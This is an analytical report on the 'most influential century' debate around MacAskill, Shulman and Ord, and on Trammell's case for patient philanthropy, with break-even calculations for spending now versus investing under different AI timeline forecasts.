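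Earlier centuries are the more serious alternatives, mainly because almost nobody was working on the long-run future then. Shulman illustrated diminishing returns with smallpox eradication, which did far more good for its cost than global health programmes do today, now that the field is more crowded. He thought that founding a field such as AI safety or population ethics achieves much more per person than expanding it by 1% later. Partly for this reason, he suggested that 1960 may have been a better time than now.

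The main disadvantage of people in earlier centuries was ignorance. MacAskill notes that an educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium. People then didn't know about the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes, and couldn't have reduced it if they had. MacAskill gives even more weight to their moral beliefs, since they accepted slavery, torture and rigid social ranks. He admits that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear. Even so, the idea of a nuclear winter dates only from the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book.

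A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off between these two considerations. Suppose that returns to spending are logarithmic, so each extra unit does good in inverse proportion to what people already spend. Suppose also, for illustration, that the stakes in 1960 were the same as today, that current spending is 100 times as high, and that an altruist today has a 60% chance of picking the right problem. An altruist in 1960 would then have done more good per unit if their chance of picking the right problem was above 0.6%. A unit would have done about eight times as much good in 1960 as today if that chance was 5%, but only a sixth as much if it was 0.1%.

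People disagree about which of those is closer to the truth. One commenter guessed that a movement in the 1950s to protect the long-run future would have spread its efforts fairly evenly over different risks. It might have studied nuclear winter decades early, and worried about a totalitarian state that could last forever. That sounds better than a 0.6% chance of doing something useful. But MacAskill doubted that returns always diminish, because most projects have fixed costs and economies of scale, so the first resources spent on a new problem may achieve very little.

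Shulman raised another difficulty with the comparison. Hardly anyone in past centuries was trying to improve the very long-run future, so to estimate what such a person could have done, you have to imagine one. The estimate then depends on which ideas you assume they had. Someone with today's ideas about AI would have been extraordinarily influential in 1950, while someone with only the common beliefs of 1600 might have done harm. MacAskill agreed that this was tricky.

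A few people in the past did seem to know that they lived at an important time, though most did not. MacAskill thought some of the American founders might be among the exceptions. John Adams, for example, wrote that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years".

At the other extreme, a commenter suggested that the most influential people lived when there were perhaps only 2,000 humans, because any one of them might have determined whether humanity survived. But the commenter then noticed that an altruist in such a group would have done the same things as everyone else, such as helping to hunt bison. These people therefore had almost no influence, if influence means the difference made by caring about the long run.

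Mogensen asks how later people could be more influential than earlier ones, given that causes come before their effects. He answers that MacAskill's definition makes this possible, because much of what earlier people achieve by shaping their successors counts as investment, not direct work. The unclear boundary between investment and direct work therefore also affects the hinge share, because 1960 is a strong rival to the present only if founding a research field counts as direct work.

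The hinge share also depends on metaethics. MacAskill argued that people who simply want their current values to win have less reason to think that others with more knowledge would use resources better. A Victorian might have known that later people would understand the world better and still not have wanted them to shape the future, because their values would differ. If there are moral truths to discover, as MacAskill is inclined to think, later knowledge matters more. This favours the present over 1900, but it also lowers the absolute influence of people who have to act before they know those truths.

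A hinge share of 0.5 seems a reasonable middle estimate. It would fit someone who gives earlier centuries a 40% chance of ranking first and later ones 10%, but 0.2 or 0.8 would be hard to rule out. The share is higher if earlier centuries are excluded. One commenter thought this century had a good chance of being the most influential ever, and a substantially better chance of being the most influential from now on. In the example above, excluding earlier centuries and dividing their 40% proportionally between this century and later ones raises the hinge share to 0.83 and the 6% estimate to 10%.

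### Giving the forecast only partial trust

Someone might accept each step of the case formula and still not trust the result. One way to express this is to average it with a tiny prior, using a weight for how much you trust the formula:

trust × 6% + (1 − trust) × 0.001%

The 0.001% is MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000. A trust of 2% gives about 0.12%, and a trust of 17% gives about 1.02%, so levels of trust between 2% and 17% reproduce his range. The prior contributes less than 0.001 percentage points in both cases. If the forecast of AI is 80% instead of 40%, the formula gives 12%, and a trust of 0.8% to 8% reproduces the same range.

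MacAskill never presented his range this way, but he agreed with Ord that his prior would "get washed out" by models in which our unusual position in history matters. A mixture like this one is such a model.

The calculation is legitimate if the weight is the probability that the formula is sound and the tiny prior is what you would believe if the formula were unsound.

The tiny prior fails that test because, even if every argument about AI is worthless, the general facts about our time remain, and MacAskill's 0.1% to 1% rests on those alone. If you fall back on 0.1%, trusting the formula 2% gives 0.22%, and trusting it less can't bring the result below 0.1%.

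Using 1 in 100,000 as the fallback prior also makes the answer depend on the number of centuries, a number that cancels out of the case formula. That prior is right only if the arrival of AI is no evidence of how influential a century is. The century in which AI is built would then be no more likely to be the most influential than the 40,000th century after it. Few people would believe that on reflection, even among those who think lock-in is unlikely.

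The weight is harder to judge. In MacAskill's false-alarm calculation, a century that looks like the hinge has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being it. That figure is already a probability for the hinge hypothesis and includes the prior, so using it as the weight, which gives about 0.007%, wrongly counts the prior twice.

Suppose instead that, before hearing any arguments, you would have given a 10% chance that sound reasoning of this kind about our century exists. Assume that sound reasoning always looks convincing. If mistaken reasoning looks just as convincing 1% of the time, your trust should rise to 92% once you find the arguments convincing. For your trust to end at 17%, mistaken reasoning would have to look that convincing 54% of the time. Even if it looked that convincing every time, your trust would still be 10%. You could end at 2% only if you started at 2% or lower, before you had found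 anything wrong with the arguments.

The initial 10% is a guess, and a person who has seen many clever arguments fail might start well below it. But they would need to check that their inputs don't already include this doubt. Suppose they set the lock-in probability at 30% because they are 60% confident in the arguments and think lock-in has a 50% chance if the arguments are right and a negligible chance otherwise. Cutting the result to 17% of its value because they distrust the arguments would then count their doubt twice.

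A trust weight is therefore a fair way to allow for errors in the formula, but weights as low as 2% need a separate argument. Someone who gives the formula 50% weight, and the other 50% to a fallback estimate of 0.1% to 1%, gets an overall estimate of 3% to 3.5%.

### Three readers and a shorter timeline

To see how much news about AI should change your answer, suppose three readers each put the chance of transformative AI this century at 40%, then learn something that raises their estimate to 80%.

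The first reader started from a uniform prior, updated on the general facts, and reached 0.1%. Even if this century could be the most influential only if AI arrives, an 80% chance of AI would raise that estimate to 0.2% and certainty would raise it to 0.25%, so no change in timelines would bring this reader near 10%.

A reader who accepts the 40% forecast for AI this century but still puts the hinge hypothesis at 1 in 100,000 must believe that, if AI does arrive, the chance that this century is the most influential is at most 1 in 40,000. Unless they have a separate reason to think AI wouldn't matter, accepting the forecast should already have raised their probability for the hypothesis enormously. Later raising the forecast from 40% to 80% should change it much less.

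The second reader uses Laplace's rule and counts lives, which gives a 5% chance of a decisive event this century. With a 50% chance that such an event makes its century the most influential, the answer is 2.5%. The rule doesn't take news about AI as an input, so this reader has to split the 5% by cause. If AI accounts for three of the five percentage points, doubling the AI forecast raises those three to six. The total becomes 8%, and the answer rises from 2.5% to 4%.

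The three percentage points for AI imply only a 7.5% chance of lock-in if AI arrives, because 40% × 7.5% = 3%. A reader who believes that chance is 30% should already assign 12% to AI alone, before the news. They should then replace the 5% with an estimate built from causes, rather than add it to the 12%, because Ord's rule also covers lock-in from AI.

The third reader relies on the forecast and simply doubles the 6% to 12%.

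| Reader | AI at 40% | AI at 80% | AI certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.1% | at most 0.2% | at most 0.25% |
| Laplace prior | 2.5% | 4% | 4.8% |
| Forecast-led | 6% | 12% | 15% |

Most news about timelines is less dramatic than this, because it only moves the expected date of AI within the century. For example, the median answer in AI Impacts' survey went from 2047 to 2042, and both dates are well before 2100. Such news should hardly change the uniform or Laplace reader's answer, and it changes the third reader's answer only if the date of AI affects the lock-in probability or the hinge share.

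Suppose the third reader gives AI an 80% chance this century, half of it before 2050. They think lock-in has a 40% chance if AI comes before 2050 and a 20% chance if it comes later, because a sudden arrival leaves less time to prepare. With a hinge share of 0.5, the answer is 12%:

(40% × 40% + 40% × 20%) × 0.5 = 12%

Now a run of surprising results moves 20 percentage points from after 2050 to before it. The chance of AI this century is still 80%, and the answer rises to 14%:

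(60% × 40% + 20% × 20%) × 0.5 = 14%

An earlier arrival could also change the hinge share, but the direction is unclear. Fewer people would have had time to join the field, so each would have more influence, but they would have had less time to learn what helps.

A reader who used the 2050 forecast as if it covered the whole century would react far too strongly to the same news. With the lock-in probability fixed at 30%, their estimate would rise by half, from 6% to 9%, when it should rise by a sixth.

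## How high must the probability be before spending now beats investing?

The threshold depends on how much more good the same resources do in the most influential century, or "hinge", than at other times, and on how likely the next century is to be the hinge instead. If a donor's money grows 2% a year faster than the cost of doing good, it can do 7.2 times as much good after a century. A donor who thinks the hinge has 100 times the influence of an ordinary century should then spend now if the chance that this century is the hinge is above about 6%, assuming the next century can't be. If the next century has a 1% chance of being the hinge, the threshold rises to about 14%.

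### What grows

The case for waiting comes mainly from Philip Trammell, the economist whose model of philanthropic timing MacAskill used. Trammell explained the case in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). A patient philanthropist invests money and gives it away much later, perhaps centuries after the donor's death.

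Trammell argues that a patient donor can gain from other people's impatience. Most people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, and care less about their descendants than about themselves. These preferences set the interest rate. Suppose investments return 6% a year, while the cost of making someone better off by a given amount rises by 4% a year because people are getting richer. The gap of about 2% is what investors demand for waiting. A donor who doesn't mind when the benefit comes can earn that 2% every year, so after a century the donation would provide about 7.2 times as much benefit (1.02^100).

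Land prices show the same thing. According to Trammell, a 100-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright, so someone who buys land and sells such a lease pays about 10% of the full price for the use of the land after the first century.

Harris's *Summary*, an outline of MacAskill's paper for the Global Priorities Institute, gives a more dramatic example, in which $1 invested at 5% a year above inflation becomes $17,000 after 200 years. That figure is adjusted for inflation, but the price of doing good may rise faster than inflation. MacAskill adds that if the return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of the economy grows only sevenfold over 200 years. The share matters more than the dollar amount if donors are competing for influence, for example over the constitution of a world government.

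Trammell also worked out how long a donor would have to invest before giving the money to investors in rich countries would create more welfare than giving it to the world's poorest people today. With returns of 4.4% a year and incomes growing by 2% a year, the answer is 279 years. By then the fund would have grown 165,000-fold, and the investors receiving it would be 250 times richer than they are now. He doesn't recommend doing this. The example is meant to show that waiting can do more good even if the money is eventually used poorly, though it assumes that extra money never stops improving people's lives.

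*Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, a forum post, points out that poor people can invest too. If a donor gave them $10 billion now and they put it in an index fund earning 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion by 2126, as much as if the donor had invested it at the same return. But many recipients would spend the money because they need it now. If you think their choice shows what is best for them, you have a reason to give them the money now. Trammell thinks economists often confuse people's preferences with their welfare, so he would attribute at least some of that choice to the impatience that makes waiting worthwhile.

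### What is lost

A fund can lose its money to a government, a war or a bad investment, and its trustees can drift from the founder's values. Trammell took a quick look at foundations and other institutions from the past thousand years that had clear aims and were meant to last. He very tentatively estimated the combined rate of drift and expropriation at about 0.5% a year, which means an institution lasts about 200 years on average before either happens. At that rate, 61% of funds would still be serving their purpose after a century, but only 0.7% after a thousand years.

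His examples show how hard that rate is to measure. Benjamin Franklin left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest over a few hundred years. As Trammell recalled, Philadelphia spent its share after about a century, and Boston put its share into bonds with low returns. An American set up a trust to pay out in a thousand years because he wanted to make his distant descendants rich. His children sued, partly on the grounds that the trust would take over the world, and a judge gave them the money. Islamic charitable endowments called waqfs did much better. At their height they owned a large share of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire, but most eventually lost their property.

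A fund can also stick to its original purpose for too long. ScotsCare, a charity set up centuries ago for poor Scots in London, still has that purpose although the need has shrunk. Drift from the founder's aims is harmful if trustees become selfish, but it may be an improvement if the founder was wrong about what matters.

If values drift by more than 2% a year, the gain in the 6% and 4% example disappears. Trammell accepts that his argument about rich investors fails if the rate of drift exceeds ordinary people's rate of impatience. He replies that nobody knows the rate of drift, and that this uncertainty favours waiting. If drift is certain to be 2% a year, 13% of the money will still be serving its purpose after a century. If it is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the expected share is 51%, almost all of it from the case without drift. So a donor who expects fast drift can still have a good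 reason to save, if there is a real chance that drift will be slow.

But if a fund survives, it also becomes enormous. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, pointed out that an extra dollar does less good in a huge fund, and that people might be more likely to confiscate a fund that owned much of the economy. Trammell suggested spreading the money among many donors who coordinate their spending, which would protect it better against theft than against a government that taxed every donor.

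Stock market figures also overstate the gains from investing. The American market has returned over 7% a year for a century, but investors in Russia lost everything, and a long-run average should include their losses. Trammell uses lower returns in his work for this reason.

### How fast to spend

Saving everything is rarely the best policy for a large funder, because the first dollars spent in any year do the most good. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, begins with a simple case in which a household decides how fast to spend a fixed budget. The same mathematics applies to a donor who is the only funder of a cause. Let r be the interest rate, δ the rate at which the donor discounts the future, and γ a measure of how quickly extra spending loses value. The best share of the budget to spend each year is

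α = (rγ − r + δ)/γ

For a patient donor, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, expropriation or drift. Suppose r is 5% and δ is 1%. If γ is 1, benefits are logarithmic and α equals δ, at 1%. If γ is 2, extra spending loses value faster and α rises to 3%. If γ is 0.5, the formula gives −3%, and there is no best schedule because waiting longer is always better.

In the logarithmic case, a donor living at a typical time should therefore spend a share of their assets each year equal to the discount rate. Trammell compared this with his rough estimate that the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, was spending 5% of its assets a year. He thought this rate was a little high, but also thought there was a one in three chance he would decide within five years that he should have advised people to save less.

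The rest of the paper adds a second, less patient funder. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder pays for everything early on, and the patient one spends nothing until later. When impatient funders hold nearly all the money for a cause, the patient one should be willing to give up almost its whole budget to avoid a law that forces charitable funds to pay out a minimum each year. In this model, though, no period is more influential than another.

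In the interview, Trammell says that spending now requires this century to be only "the most important one out of the next 10 or something", because a fund is unlikely to last longer than that. It isn't clear to him that this century meets even that condition. He gives no probability that this is the most influential century, or that transformative AI will arrive by any particular date. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, leans towards about 10% for this century being an especially good opportunity.

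A donor also has to decide when within the century to spend. If influence stayed at the same high level for the next 400 years, Trammell would still invest for most of that period and spend perhaps in year 350. Spending a lot immediately is justified only if this year or this decade is exceptional.

Some of what makes a period important should affect interest rates. If everyone knew that the risk of extinction was 1% a year, investors would demand annual returns about one percentage point higher, which would cancel out that reason to spend now. It wouldn't cancel out if investors didn't see the danger. Nor would it if donors could reduce the danger, because that work is worth more while the danger is high.

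### The break-even probability

The thresholds below are this report's own calculations, not Trammell's or MacAskill's. They assume that investing gains 2% a year after all losses. With Trammell's figure of 0.5% a year for losses to value drift and expropriation, investment returns would have to exceed growth in the cost of doing good by about 2.5 percentage points a year.

Give an ordinary century an influence of 1 and the hinge an influence of H. Let p be the probability that this century is the hinge. A unit spent now does an expected pH + (1 − p) of good. If the next century is sure to be ordinary, the same unit invested until then does 7.2. Spending now is better if

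p > 6.2/(H − 1)

If the hinge century is at most 7.2 times as influential as an ordinary one, spending now isn't justified even if it is certain that this century is the hinge.

But the next century might be the hinge too, and a donor who saved would have 7.2 times as much to use in it. If the probability of that is q, the condition becomes

p > 7.2q + 6.2/(H − 1)

| Influence of the hinge (H) | Threshold if q is 0 | If q is 0.1% | If q is 1% | If q is 5% |
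|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 70% | 77% | never |
| 100 | 6.3% | 7.0% | 14% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 7.9% | 37% |

Spending now beats investing only if p is more than 7.2 times q, however large H is. A uniform prior gives the two centuries the same chance, so it always favours saving, whether that chance is one in a million or one in ten. Only evidence specific to this century can justify spending now. The general facts behind MacAskill's 0.1% to 1% don't change the ratio of p to q much, because they also apply to the next few centuries and so raise both probabilities.

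The thresholds are also sensitive to the return. With a net gain of 1% a year instead of 2%, money does only 2.7 times as much good after a century, and the threshold for an H of 100 and a q of 0 falls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

MacAskill uses a similar comparison to explain when to pass resources on. Suppose your best option today is worth 1, and a future person has a 10% chance of an option worth 2 and a 90% chance of one worth 0.5. The future person's option is worth 0.65 on average, so spending now is better. But this example leaves out growth, and if the resources would grow 7.2-fold in the meantime, passing them on is worth 4.7 on average.

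The thresholds suit a small donor, whose spending hardly affects how much the next dollar achieves. A donor who provides most of the money for a cause should divide it between periods. If benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, each period's share of the budget, measured in today's money, should be proportional to its expected influence multiplied by the chance that the fund lasts until then, whatever the interest rate.

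For example, with ten ordinary centuries and Trammell's 0.5% a year, this century should get 40% of the budget. A 1% chance that it is the hinge, with an H of 100, raises its share to 57%. If every later century also has a 1% chance, the share goes back to 40%.

### Will later donors know more?

MacAskill's other argument for saving is that influence has grown along with knowledge and opportunities and will keep growing, so the people who inherit our resources should be more influential than we are. He thinks this counts against the hinge hypothesis whatever your prior.

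MacAskill's comparison with Europeans in 1600 makes the part of this argument about the past plausible. He also checks it against attempts to help people alive at the time, where you might expect opportunities to have got worse as the world became richer. In the 1920s, donors had no cheap lifesaving medicines to give to the poorest people. By the 1970s they did, and smallpox eradication was a spectacular success, but MacAskill doubts that donors could have picked it in advance over the many aid projects that failed.

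He lists gaps in present knowledge that later generations might fill. We don't know how large a disaster civilisation could recover from, and we have no good theory for comparing a tiny chance of enormous value with a safer but smaller benefit. People with better answers might choose quite different projects. If we are mistaken enough about morality, our best efforts might do harm.

If better knowledge doubled the influence of an ordinary century, invested money would do 14.5 times as much good instead of 7.2. With an H of 100 and no chance of a later hinge, the threshold would rise from 6.3% to 14%.

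The argument seems to imply that every generation should save. MacAskill answers that learning will eventually slow down, and that each generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence. At some point, waiting will lose more than it gains.

Lempel raised the possibility that donors in the 1950s to 1970s could have done very well, since preventing nuclear war and eliminating smallpox were already priorities. Trammell suspected that this view relied on hindsight, because donors at the time had to choose among everyone who seemed promising, without knowing who would turn out to be right.

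A larger problem is that the trend comes from a period without lock-in. If AI lets a government enforce its constitution forever, people in the next century may understand ethics far better but be unable to act on that understanding. The argument therefore works well for ordinary centuries but barely applies to a century in which lock-in happens.

### How an AI forecast changes the decision

An AI forecast affects both the chance that this is the most influential century and the value of waiting. If, as before, lock-in has a 30% chance given transformative AI this century and the hinge share is 0.5, raising the AI forecast from 40% to 80% raises p from 6% to 12%. It also raises the chance of lock-in from 12% to 24%, which makes waiting less valuable because a fund may have nothing useful left to buy after lock-in.

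Trammell makes this second point for good outcomes as well. If AI creates a utopia, there will be no problems left for the fund to solve. But he also thinks AI could make saving more attractive by raising investment returns, helping donors turn money into good outcomes, and making property more secure. An institution run with AI's help might also keep its founder's values for a very long time.

The table shows how influential the hinge has to be before spending now beats investing, assuming the next century can't be the hinge. The last column also assumes that AI without lock-in makes invested money ten times as useful as it would otherwise be.

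| AI this century | H needed if lock-in doesn't affect savings | If lock-in makes savings worthless | If AI without lock-in also makes savings ten times as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 105 | 91 | 395 |
| 80% | 53 | 39 | 343 |

The tenfold gain matters far more than the risk of losing the savings, and is also the least certain number in the table. Fast growth helps a patient donor only if it widens the gap between investment returns and the rise in the cost of doing good. If the economy grew by 30% a year and investments returned 32%, the fund's share of the economy would grow by only 1.5% a year.

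The AI forecast matters more if a hinge could also come in the next century. Suppose that if AI doesn't come this century, it has an even chance of coming in the next, with the same lock-in probability and hinge share. If the probability of AI this century is 40%, q is 4.5%, which is so close to the 6% for this century that saving is better however large H is. If the probability is 80%, q falls to 1.5%, and spending now is better if H is above about 400 and lock-in makes savings worthless. Both results leave out the tenfold gain. A higher probability of AI this century therefore strengthens the case for spending now partly by making a hinge in the next century less likely.

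Donors can also wait for a few years instead of a century. If money grows by a net 2% a year and becomes worthless after lock-in, waiting another year is better unless the chance of lock-in during that year is above about 2%. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 is equivalent to 2.8% a year if the yearly chance is constant. If the chance of lock-in given transformative AI is 30%, the yearly chance of lock-in is 0.9%, so the risk of losing the money doesn't by itself justify spending it now. With a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2035 and a 60% chance of lock-in if it arrives, the yearly chance of lock-in is 4.4%, which favours spending now.

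This agrees with what Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues. He thought people who expect transformative AI within about a decade have an important but brief opportunity to spend. For people who expect it later, he found it unclear whether to spend now or wait for a better time.

The yearly comparison assumes that money does the same amount of good whenever it is spent before lock-in. Early spending may do more, because some projects have to happen in order. Wiblin compared this to constructing a building, where the lower floors have to come first. A donor who saves everything for the year before AI arrives may be unable to fit ten years of research into one, however much they spend. Trammell replied that diminishing returns already account for much of this, since they give donors a reason to spread out their spending. Some projects will also be ready to start later. That reply is weaker if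 AI sets a deadline, because a ten-year project that starts five years before lock-in may achieve nothing.

Money may also be of little use once an influential moment arrives. Trammell doubted that money could have done much during the Cuban missile crisis, when the outcome depended on a few political leaders. A patient donor who expects a sudden AI crisis may have to pay for expertise and political connections well in advance.

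### When a 1% chance is enough

A 1% chance that this is the most influential century can justify spending now if every later century is much less likely to be. If the next century has no chance of being the most influential, spending now is better when money does more than about 625 times as much good in the most influential century as in an ordinary one. If the next century has a 0.1% chance, that multiple has to be above about 2,300. Once the chance reaches 0.14%, investing is better however large the multiple is.

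The decision therefore depends largely on how likely it is that people will later have better reason to think they are at the hinge. If there is a one in five chance that people in the next century will have good grounds for putting the probability that they are at the hinge at 10%, q is already at least 2%. A donor with a p of 1% should then save even if the money earns no return.

A 1% probability is a stronger reason to spend now if nobody can pass resources very far into the future, because there are then fewer later centuries in which to spend them instead. MacAskill credits Greg Lewis with the point that only times our savings can reach matter, but he warns against ruling out periods longer than 1,000 years altogether. A fund that lasted that long might own a significant fraction of the world's wealth, so even a very small chance of that could have great expected value.

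*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* argues that so much is at stake in the long-run future that even a 0.1% chance of being at the hinge might make reducing extinction risk better than activities with only short-run benefits. MacAskill found it plausible that people should put significant resources into such work whether they put that chance at 0.1% or 30%. But this argument compares work on extinction risk with ordinary charity, so a donor who accepts it still has to compare that work with saving.

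Trammell adds that you can spend saved money later, but you can't get it back once it's spent. This favours saving when you are unsure. But he recognises that saving is also irreversible if a donor passes up a chance to prevent an existential catastrophe and the catastrophe happens.
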